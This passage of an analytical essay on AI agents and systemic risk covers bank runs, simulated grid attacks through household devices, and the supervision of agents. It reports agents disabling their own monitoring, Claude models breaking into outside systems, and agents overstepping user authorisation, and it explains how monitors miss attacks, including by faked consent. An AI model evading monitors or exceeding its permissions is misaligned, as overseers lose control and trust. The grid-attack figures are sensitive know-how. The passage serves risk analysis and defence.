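The Binance theft was very large, but it wasn't a catastrophe in the sense used here. Binance had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, two days after the theft, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expected the company to survive. A theft threatens the wider financial system when the company can't absorb the loss and other institutions fail or stop lending as a result. A smaller theft from a weaker institution could therefore do more harm, particularly one that had borrowed from banks.

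Regulators are at least as concerned that many firms will act alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead trading firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, making a shock worse. It also warned about many firms depending on a few AI providers. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. Those authorities would struggle to determine how many banks relied on the same model.

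Agents could contribute to a crisis without anyone stealing anything. In March 2023, depositors withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning. Most of the deposits belonged to companies with balances far above the insured limit. Suppose 10,000 companies each let an agent move $4 million to whichever bank looks safest. If the agents use the same model and read the same rumour, they could withdraw $40 billion within minutes. Every payment would be authorised, within its limit and sent to an account the company owns, so fraud checks would have no basis for stopping it. A system-wide cap would slow the withdrawals, but a bank's other customers could also leave if they heard it had begun blocking them.

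## Whether many small devices can bring down a power grid

Power grids, like banks, can fail when too many people do the same thing at once. Attacks on the grid through household appliances are the most thoroughly studied way that small connected devices could cause a catastrophe, so they are the best available test of the premise that some combinations of devices are catastrophic.

### Frequency, reserves and load shedding

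Grids store very little electricity, so generators must always produce as much as people are using. Most large generators are heavy spinning machines, and their speed sets the grid's *frequency*, normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the machines' motion, so they slow down and the frequency drops. The more heavy machinery is spinning, the more *inertia* the grid has, and the more slowly the frequency drops. Wind and solar farms typically add little inertia, so a grid that relies on them leaves less time to correct a shortfall.

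Operators keep generating capacity in reserve for these moments. Within seconds, some generators automatically raise their output to stop the frequency from falling, and over the following minutes other reserves bring it back to normal. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages, sparing critical sites such as hospitals. This deliberate small blackout, called *under-frequency load shedding*, prevents a larger one. In Texas, relays cut 5% of demand at 59.3 hertz and a total of 25% by 58.3 hertz. Without load shedding, generators would eventually disconnect to avoid damage, and each disconnection would lower the frequency further.

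Power lines can fail in a similar chain. Electricity divides among the available lines according to physical laws, regardless of the operator's wishes. If one line carries too much, a relay disconnects it and its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Engineers call this a *cascading failure*. To guard against it, operators follow the *N−1 rule*, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any single component, such as a line or a power station.

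### One million devices and 3 gigawatts

A million devices that each draw 3 kilowatts, about as much as a slow home car charger, together draw 3 gigawatts (GW). Continental Europe's grid operators have long prepared for a sudden loss of that size. They sized their fastest reserves to contain a 3 GW imbalance in either direction because that was the worst combination of outages they expected, according to Italy's energy regulator, ARERA (2025). Their association, ENTSO-E, found that these reserves had been enough in practice. In December 2025, ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* replaced the fixed figure with a method based on probabilities. The French utility EDF understood 3 GW to remain the minimum, according to its comments in an earlier consultation (ENTSO-E, 2023).

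Switching on a million devices together would therefore take the grid to the limit of its fastest reserves, but not past it. An attacker would probably need to control many more than a million, because a charger can add demand only if a car is plugged in and not already charging. If one charger in five meets that condition, the attacker needs control of five million. Fewer would be needed if the grid were already using some of its reserves for an ordinary fault when the attack came.

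### Simulated attacks on demand

Nobody can test this on a working grid, so the evidence comes from simulations. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) assumed that an attacker had already taken control of many appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and simulated switching them all at once. To study the effect on frequency, they used a simplified model of the western American grid with nine nodes (points where lines meet) and 315 MW of demand. A sudden 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect within ten seconds. An increase of that size would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters.

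The simulations of cascading failures used data from the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, with 3,120 nodes and 21 GW of demand. A 1% rise in demand, which would take about 210,000 air conditioners, caused 263 lines to fail over five rounds and cut off 86% of demand. With data from the summer of 2004, the same 1% rise disconnected one line and no customers, and even a 10% rise cut off only 46% of demand. The condition of the grid at the time evidently mattered more than the number of devices.

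Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some of the controls that limit damage after a first failure, so their cascades may be a worst case. They also point out that the attacker's devices would all have to be in the area one grid serves. Criminals have assembled networks of hundreds of thousands of hijacked devices before, but those devices could be anywhere in the world.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, ran similar attacks with the protective equipment included. When they raised demand by 15% on the nine-node model without load shedding, all the generators disconnected, but when they included it, relays cut off 15% of demand and every generator and line kept running. The two runs differed only in load shedding, so this is clear evidence that leaving it out exaggerates the danger.

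The main test used a model of a real North American region with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 GW of demand. The region's grid operator collaborated on the study and required that its name be kept confidential.

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 0.8 million | No protective equipment activated |
| 10% rise | 8 million | Relays cut off 5% of demand, and no further line or generator failed |
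| 30% rise | 24 million | Relays cut off up to 25% of demand, and parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies, but there was no general blackout |
| 30% fall | 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnected, and the frequency settled near normal |

Huang and colleagues trace the Polish result partly to a model that removed lines as soon as they overloaded. A real line heats up and sags, but its relay may leave it running for some time if the overload is small. They also suspect that the grid in the Polish data did not meet the N−1 rule. They note that Texas holds 2,700 MW of reserves in case two nuclear units fail together. Those reserves should be enough to cover a demand increase equal to 1% of the state's peak, which is only about 700 MW.

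That argument is strong for frequency but weaker for power lines, because extra demand in thousands of homes sends power along different lines than a failed power station does. Huang and colleagues reply that a 1% rise in demand would increase the flow on most lines by only about 1%. Their estimate assumes that the attacker's devices are spread evenly across the region.

Their results are also less reassuring than the paper's title implies. Cutting 5% of demand in a region of this size means disconnecting customers who use about 4 GW, probably more than a million homes. In one test that first raised demand and then lowered it, the frequency levelled off at 61.7 hertz. The model's generators disconnect immediately at 61.8 hertz, but they also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 hertz, so they would have disconnected unless something lowered the frequency in time. Every result also assumes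 that the protective equipment works, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some past blackouts began when a badly configured protective device failed to act.

Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, dropped the assumption that the attacker switches devices everywhere at once. Cardenas had also worked on the paper by Huang and colleagues, so this was partly a test of his earlier conclusion. The researchers used a standard 39-node model of the New England grid with 6.1 GW of demand, included more kinds of protection than the earlier paper had, and gave the attacker 150,000 devices of 3 kW each, equivalent to one device in about one home in 14.

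Attacks on the whole grid at once caused a blackout less than 4% of the time, even with 500,000 devices, which agrees with the 2019 result. An attacker who knew where and when the grid was weakest did far better, scoring around 90% on a measure that combines the share of attempts that caused a blackout with the share of real opportunities that the attacker spotted. Load shedding failed to stop these attacks because it removed demand evenly across the grid, while the shortage was in one area.

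Shekari and colleagues' result is good evidence that an informed attacker needs fewer devices, but not that 150,000 devices could black out a real region. They call their model larger than the New York and California systems combined, yet its demand of 6.1 GW is a fraction of either system's peak. The most effective attacks also used devices at only three of the model's 39 nodes. If the devices are spread evenly, those three nodes have about 11,500 of them, which draw 35 MW, or 0.6% of demand. A model that collapses after so small a change may be running closer to its limits than a real grid would, a doubt Huang and colleagues also raised about the Polish data.

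The attacks were also fairly easy to weaken. Errors averaging 5% in the attacker's supply and demand data reduced the better method's performance by about 26%. Reprogramming the load shedding to start where voltage was falling fastest also reduced that method's performance sharply, although the researchers say the change needs more testing against natural faults. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2019) proposes running the grid with enough spare line capacity for a sudden jump in demand. On the same 39-node system, this raised operating costs by about 6% and let the grid withstand a 9% jump, according to Route Fifty (2019). The same article cites an official at a US energy laboratory who thought such attacks were unlikely at the time but might become more likely.

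### Solar inverters and the edge of load shedding

A sudden loss of supply lowers the grid's frequency just as a jump in demand does, and small devices now produce a lot of Europe's power. Solar panels need an *inverter* to convert their output into the kind of current the grid uses, and owners often monitor and control their inverters through the maker's servers. Forescout (2025) reported 46 new flaws in products from three of the ten leading makers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some could have let an attacker take control of a maker's entire fleet of inverters. The makers have since fixed the flaws.

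Forescout, citing earlier research, estimates that losing 4.5 GW of power would pull Europe's grid frequency down to 49 hertz, where operators have to shed load. That is less than 2% of the continent's 270 GW of solar capacity, but the percentage assumes panels at full power. On a dull day when they produce a fifth of that, the attacker would need more than 8% of them, and at night there would be no solar output to remove. Forescout did find the flaws, but their effect on the grid is an estimate, and the company sells products that protect networks like these.

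If the 4.5 GW figure is right, harm to the grid rises sharply once the number of devices passes a threshold. Half a million devices of 3 kW would take up half of Europe's fastest reserves, and customers would notice nothing. A million would take up all of them. At 1.5 million, relays would start disconnecting customers, so the last half-million devices would do far more harm than the first million. This supports the premise that harm grows faster than the number of devices. It does so for a different reason than the growth in input-to-action pairs, because the threshold would exist even if no device could influence another. A grid can therefore look safe for years while the number of devices approaches the threshold.

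Flaws in manufacturers' servers deserve the most attention because they can expose every customer at once, as with DJI's vacuums. Of the 93 older flaws in solar power systems that Forescout catalogued, a quarter were in manufacturers' servers and only 15% directly affected inverters.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, describes a similar failure in its *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information*. In this hypothetical scenario, an attacker gets in through badly configured cloud permissions, then floods a widely used API that controls small generators, and 1,500 MW of solar power goes offline. NERC wrote the example for an industry survey and gives no simulation or probability. The loss is also well below the 2,700 MW that Texas keeps in reserve, though two such losses together would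 exceed it.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

Generators can keep running after their control channel fails, although NERC's scenario assumes that they stop. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes an attack on 29 December 2025 that damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the grid would have remained stable.

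This attack did not come close to causing a blackout, but it is the best real evidence that many small generators share the same weaknesses. Most of the farms used the same model of controller with its default login. Every farm had the same brand of firewall, which allowed logins with only a password. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites, so a single stolen password could have given access to many of them. The damage seems to have been at least partly automated.

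A small difference between sites was enough to stop a method that had worked elsewhere. Some operators' computers had a different administrator password from the one the attackers knew. The attackers failed to break it and left those computers undamaged.

The attackers also hit two plants that produce both heat and power. At the larger one, which supplies heat to almost half a million customers, security software blocked their attempt to destroy data. At a smaller plant serving 50,000 residents, they stopped a steam turbine, but staff responded quickly and the heating stayed on. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that they came in through a private mobile network that let any connected device contact any other. Many Polish organisations used the same configuration. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attackers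 to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group.

Weaknesses like these are also common outside Poland. Idaho National Laboratory's *Navigating U.S. Standards and Regulation for Digital Energy Systems* (2026) cites research that found about 35,000 solar management systems exposed to the internet, and most small grid devices in the United States fall outside mandatory federal cybersecurity rules.

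### How long a blackout would last

A regional blackout supports premise 3 only if it is also prolonged. Customers who lose power through load shedding usually get it back within hours, once operators have found enough supply. After a complete collapse, operators have to restart the grid in separate sections and reconnect them. Huang and colleagues expect this to take several days.

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power when voltage rose too high and generators disconnected one after another. The first disconnections removed roughly 2 GW, less than the 3 GW that Europe's fastest reserves cover, and load shedding didn't stop the collapse. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Operators had restored nearly all supply by the next morning. The blackout shows that a regional grid can collapse even when the initial loss is within those reserves, because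 voltage can fail as well as frequency. It also suggests that a single collapse might not last long enough to count as a catastrophe, though a day without electricity can still kill people.

An attacker could make the blackout last longer by interfering with the restart. Operators restart the grid in sections, which are small at first and have little inertia, so a smaller jump in demand can destabilize them. On the nine-node model, Soltan and colleagues found that a jump of 10% to 20% could make the restart fail, compared with 20% to 30% to bring down the grid while it was running. But the attacker's devices also need electricity and an internet connection, and operators can leave residential areas disconnected until the rest of the grid is stable. Nobody has simulated an attack on a restart under these conditions on a model of realistic size. The evidence therefore makes premise 3 plausible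 for power grids but doesn't establish it. Large-scale load shedding looks achievable for an attacker with several million devices, but a blackout lasting many days would also require failed protections or repeated attacks on the restart.

### What agents would add

None of these attacks requires an operator's agent. Soltan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that thermostats and home assistants can control several appliances at once. Agents make the problem worse only if they bring more devices under one controller or make separate devices act together more often.

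AI agents could well remove much of the protection that a grid gets from having many brands of device on the market. Suppose five makers have each sold 400,000 chargers of 3 kW. An attacker who takes over one maker's servers can switch 1.2 GW on or off, which Europe's reserves can absorb. If half of the owners let the same AI company's agent run their charger, whoever controls that company's servers can switch a million chargers from all five makers, or 3 GW.

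This is an inference, because none of these studies measured how many high-power devices any agent service controls, though researchers have demonstrated that one company's flaw can expose its whole fleet. Prompt injection would also be an unreliable way to bring down a grid, since a million agents would read the planted text at different times and some would ignore it. A compromised server or a faulty update at the AI company is a more plausible cause.

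Agents could also act together without any attacker. If a million agents each pause a car charger until electricity gets cheaper at five o'clock, as in the smart-home example, 3 GW of demand arrives at once, although every agent has stayed within its permissions and saved its owner money. Grid operators have long dealt with something similar. ENTSO-E (2012) distinguishes imbalances caused by the electricity market, which pass within minutes, from outages, which last until reserves replace the lost power. A million chargers would keep drawing power for hours, but operators could forecast a jump that happened every evening and schedule generation for it. A jump they had not seen before, such as one that followed a false report of a price rise or an update to a widely used model, would be harder to handle.

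A random delay in each charger solves much of this problem. If a million chargers start at random over ten minutes, demand rises by about 300 MW a minute instead of 3 GW at once. Britain has required such a delay in new home chargers since 2022. Because the delay is built into the charger, it works however badly the agent behaves, unless the agent can turn it off. British rules let the owner override the delay, and an agent told to charge as cheaply as possible might do so on the owner's behalf. No study has measured how often agents would do this.

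The same fleet could help the grid. Chargers that pause when the frequency drops could remove gigawatts of demand within seconds, faster than most power stations can respond. Each charger should measure the frequency itself, because relying on a signal from a central controller would recreate the shared weakness.

Agents may also help attackers learn a grid's weak points and keep that knowledge up to date, as the attacker in the 2022 study needed to do. Current AI models could probably do much of this work. This too is an inference, because Shekari and colleagues didn't use an AI model. If it is correct, their results for informed attackers are a better guide to the future than the 2019 results for attackers who switch all their devices at once.

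Utilities are also adopting AI. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory assessment, describes grid operators using AI to monitor lines, isolate faults and forecast supply and demand. Large utilities can test several tools before choosing one, but small utilities usually buy a finished product and often can't get its maker to change it, so many of them may end up with the same flaw. Even an AI tool that works perfectly can make demand harder to forecast, because the data centres behind it draw power according to computing work rather than the weather or the time of day.

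Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the sector. They argue that AI can safely automate low-stakes work such as customers' energy reports, but that high-stakes functions such as automatic protection may need a fallback and manual control. NERC's survey describes a hypothetical case in which corrupted training data causes an AI system to keep raising and lowering transformer settings until customers lose power.

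This advice matters most for load shedding. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, simple relays that react to the measured frequency kept an attack with millions of devices from causing a general blackout. These relays don't respond to prompts from a language model, and they don't need an internet connection. If utilities replaced them with AI products from a few suppliers, an attacker might be able to disable the protection and switch the devices in the same attack, and the reassuring results from 2019 would no longer apply.

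## How much agent activity can be supervised

A load-shedding relay needs no supervisor, because it responds to one measurement with one fixed action. An agent chooses among many actions, so people or other software have to check what it does. According to Premise 4, their capacity to check agents grows more slowly than the harm agents could cause. The timing of the checks matters as well as the number.

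### Before, during and after an action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that humans approve an agent's important steps in advance, monitor its work live so they can interrupt it, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards. If an agent tries to open a valve that fills a chemical tank, an approval requirement holds the command until a reviewer releases it. Under live monitoring, the valve opens and someone has to notice the mistake before the tank overflows. In an audit, a reviewer reads the log the next morning.

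Only approval beforehand can prevent physical harm however fast the equipment moves. Live monitoring works if the tank takes an hour to fill, but a person can't intervene when equipment responds as fast as the smart-home lights that changed 117 milliseconds after a command. An audit may lead someone to restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo a chemical spill and at best helps prevent the next one.

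Live monitoring can also be slow, even when it works well. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing its behaviour three minutes later. The agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. That delay may be tolerable for a research task, but it would be far too long for the tank. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers measures that block an action separately from later monitoring, and assesses reversible threats separately from irreversible ones.

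An agent has to wait for approval, so operators will want to reserve it for actions that matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want approval required for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and they say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are. If the agent decided, it would not request approval for an action it had wrongly classified as safe.

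### One alarm every ten minutes

People have supervised automatic equipment in industrial control rooms for decades. An alarm there means that an operator needs to respond to something. The usual benchmark for how many alarms one person can handle comes from two documents, the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (4th ed., 2024), a guide from an association of industrial equipment users.

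The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives a target of about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes, or 144 a day, and rates more than two in ten minutes as poor. The target is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover before handling another alarm.

Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each proposes 50 consequential actions a day. At the benchmark rate of 144 checks per 24 hours, a reviewer could check 48 actions in an eight-hour shift, so checking all 10,000 would take about 210 shifts a day. That is slightly more than one shift per agent, which would defeat most of the purpose of having agents.

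Approving a request is probably quicker than handling an alarm, because the reviewer doesn't have to fix anything or wait for a tank to cool. If each request took one minute, a reviewer could handle 480 in a shift, and the company would need only 21 shifts. The IChemE Safety Centre also says its benchmarks are for process industries with centralised control rooms and that others should adjust them. The right benchmark for agents could therefore be much higher than 144. With any benchmark, 400 agents would still need twice as many reviewers as 200.

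Control-room operators can also get more alarms than they can handle. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports averages of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power, which is eight to 14 times the recommended number. In 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that operators had routinely ignored alarms, which normally numbered 300 to 400 a day. That is only two to three times the recommended number, so a company's reviewers may stop paying attention even when their workload is not far above what they can handle.

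Reducing the number of alarms helps, but perhaps not enough. At one petrochemical plant the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms accounted for 85% of alarm activity, and one went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The average rate fell by 26%, from about ten alarms every ten minutes to between seven and eight, still far above the target.

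### What people do with permission requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety. Even so, people seem to think harder about one plan than about dozens of separate commands, which suggests that operators would get more careful review by showing people plans.

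Many users let agents act without asking permission. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, describing separate Anthropic research, says that new users auto-approve everything about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They are replacing approval with live monitoring, which is reasonable for code they can restore. With an agent that controls valves, the same habit would remove approval before the agent acts, which is the check that works best against physical harm.

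Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

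These testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it wanted people to use. A trained operator responsible for a real plant might do much better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more likely to occur in other settings, because control-room operators with too many alarms behave similarly.

### A thousand alerts and ten harmful actions

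An automated monitor can examine every action and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, reviewers will receive about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 real alerts on an average day.

At the control-room benchmark, reviewing the 1,010 alerts takes about seven full daily quotas, compared with nearly 700 for reviewing all 100,000 actions. But only one alert in 106 is real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time and would have little reason to keep reading them carefully.

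Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the alerts to about 110 a day, of which one in 12 is real. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% does not fix the problem, because it adds less than one real alert a day.

Real monitors have to trade false alarms against missed violations. The monitor in Claude Code, as Anthropic first described it, has two stages. A fast filter flags actions that look suspicious, and a slower stage reasons about those. On real actions, the filter alone raised false alarms 8.5% of the time and missed 6.6% of the cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but the monitor missed 17% of those cases. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

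The company could also check only the actions that could do serious damage. If there are 2,000 of these, including all 10 harmful ones, the original monitor would produce 29 alerts, about a third of them real. The table applies each set of error rates to the same 100,000 actions.

| Monitor | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 1,010 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
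| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 110 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Code's fast filter alone | 8,510 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Code's two stages | 410 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms, checking only 2,000 high-consequence actions | 29 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, but with two harmful actions wrongly left out of the 2,000 | 28 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

Checking only high-consequence actions is the most promising of these options and the best reason to doubt premise 4 as it applies to human reviewers. It depends on knowing which actions are consequential. Unlocking a door clearly is, but a monitor that checks each action separately would miss a million car chargers switching on together, because switching on any one of them is inconsequential. Catching this requires counting actions across all the agents, much as a system-wide spending cap counts payments.

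### AI monitors that grow with the agents

Critics of premise 4 can point out that people are no longer the only supervisors. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had also shown to the 1,053 testers, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. According to Anthropic, the monitor uses so little extra computing that the company has stopped charging Claude Code users for it. A company that doubles its number of agents can double its monitoring at the same time, without hiring anyone.

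A person doesn't have to review each alert, either. When the monitor blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only if the agent is blocked three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Most of the 410 alerts in the table would therefore never reach a reviewer. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran, as an approval step would have, but without the delay of waiting for a person.

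Blocking an agent's action is usually safe in software, where it causes a short delay, but it can be dangerous in an industrial plant. An agent that can't open a cooling valve, for example, may let a tank overheat. A false alarm rate that programmers barely notice could therefore be unacceptable in a plant.

In sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose their own settings, though, so people who approved each step may have been doing riskier work. In tests by Trajectory Labs, all 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models failed with the monitor on. The models' own resistance probably explains most of that result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks bypassed.

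The monitor did less well against attacks designed to get past it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted such attacks into records of real coding work. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic says these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the monitor may miss a smaller share of ordinary mistakes. But an outsider trying to hijack an agent would be malicious and would choose whatever attack worked.

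AI has also made it possible to audit far more than people could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. At 144 a day, the rate for one control-room console, that review would have taken about 175 years. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, which happened in January and came to light only in August.

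In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misbehaviour was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the risk will rise as models become more capable, unless the monitoring improves at least as fast.

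Even if monitoring is cheap, damage can grow faster than the number of connections. If a company doubles its connections and its agents take twice as many harmful actions, a monitor that misses 5% of them will miss twice as many. If each missed action can also reach twice as many devices, the expected damage quadruples, much as it did when one agent controlled every device. If harms simply add up, a monitor with a constant error rate can keep damage in proportion to the number of connections. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 2.

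### When agents and monitors share a weakness

A second monitor helps much less if it misses the same harmful actions as the first. If two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions, 1 in 400 will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 1 in 20 will when they have identical blind spots.

Anthropic's test suggests that people and AI monitors miss some of the same dangerous commands. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands the monitor caught. Six cases are too few to be sure of this difference, but on these figures human review would add very little, raising detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible if such changes are rare enough for someone to read each request properly.

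An AI monitor may have even more in common with the agent it checks, particularly if one company trained both. Anthropic uses a Claude model to monitor Claude. It removes the agent's explanations from the record the monitor sees, so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because these can contain planted instructions. This makes the monitor much harder to fool, but in an industrial plant it would also hide sensor readings, which are tool results too. A monitor that doesn't know the pressure in a tank can't judge whether the agent should let more gas in. An operator could safely pass along readings that are only numbers, since these can't carry instructions, but a false reading would then mislead both the agent and the monitor.

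Anthropic also found that when its monitor missed harmful actions, in most cases it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent that attacked Hugging Face made a similar mistake when it treated another agent's "GO" post as permission. An attacker who can fake permission may therefore get past both the agent and its monitor.

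Monitors also depend on accurate records. Rein thinks that current AIs are still relatively bad at hiding their actions, which has made recent incidents easier to notice. But he argues that companies should distrust anything an agent writes and protect logging systems as critical infrastructure. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents be unable to write to logs, and that operators compare the findings of several independent monitors.

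Small utilities tend to buy finished products, so they will probably use whatever monitor comes with their agent rather than an independent one. If an attacker finds wording that gets past a popular monitor, or its supplier releases a faulty update, hundreds of utilities could lose their automated supervision on the same day. Most would not have enough staff to check the agents' work by hand, so they would have to stop their agents or rely on limits built into the equipment.

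## Whether least privilege still works with many devices

Supervisors who can't check everything an agent does can still limit what it is able to do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. They called this *least privilege* and valued it because it limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Two of their other principles support it. A system should refuse any access that nobody has explicitly allowed, and it should check every access instead of relying on an earlier decision.

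According to premise 5, least-privilege limits can't make up the difference between reachable harm and oversight. Whether that is true depends on how many attacks the limits stop, how much useful work they block, and how fast the effort of maintaining them grows as operators add devices.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to fix in advance

An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check that list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent works from a plain-language request that may change a minute later, so no developer can list its permissions in advance and there is no fixed program to review.

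In one example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment saying that the team is done with issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write, but it now has to read the page, including anything strangers have written there. Wiping the agent's memory before setting the new permissions is secure, but loses what the agent has learned. Keeping the memory means working out the new permissions when strangers' text is already in it. The agent may also find that issue 745 depends on another issue, which nobody knew when setting the permissions.

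Agents typically have access to all their tools, even those the task doesn't need. Christodorescu and colleagues quote OpenAI's advice to enable only the connectors needed for the current task. That is sensible, but it leaves the choice of connectors to users, who bought the agent to save time and may know nothing about security.

### Four tools and a plumber

Suppose an agent can read email, set a thermostat, unlock a front door and pay bills. Its owner, who is away for the week, says the plumber will email a time for Thursday and tells the agent to let him in, keep the house warm while he works and pay his bill. The narrowest scope that covers these tasks might look like this.

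| Tool | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Email | Read messages from the plumber's address that arrive between Monday and Friday |
| Thermostat | Choose a temperature between 17 and 20 degrees on Thursday |
| Front door | Unlock it once on Thursday, between 8 am and 6 pm, for two minutes |
| Payments | Pay up to $300, once, by Friday, to the account the owner used for the plumber last time |

Under this scope, the agent can't see email from strangers, pay a new account or open the door at night.

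Under this scope, the agent can still let in a burglar who has taken over the plumber's email account. The burglar writes that he will arrive at eleven, and the agent unlocks the empty house then, with every action within its limits. The owner can't narrow the time because she doesn't know when the plumber is coming, which is why the agent has to read his email. The scope can specify the door, the day and the duration, but safety depends on who is outside, and the agent can't determine that with any of its four tools. The owner could require the agent to send her a picture from a doorbell camera and wait for her approval. That would probably work, but she would be relying on oversight again.

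### Fixed scopes and credentials that expire

The plumber's scope covers one job. A permanent scope would also have to cover cleaners, deliveries and visiting relatives, so it would probably allow messages from any contact and unlocking on any day. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) similarly say that rules loose enough for every task are too broad to block attacks, while rules that suit one task are too narrow for the others.

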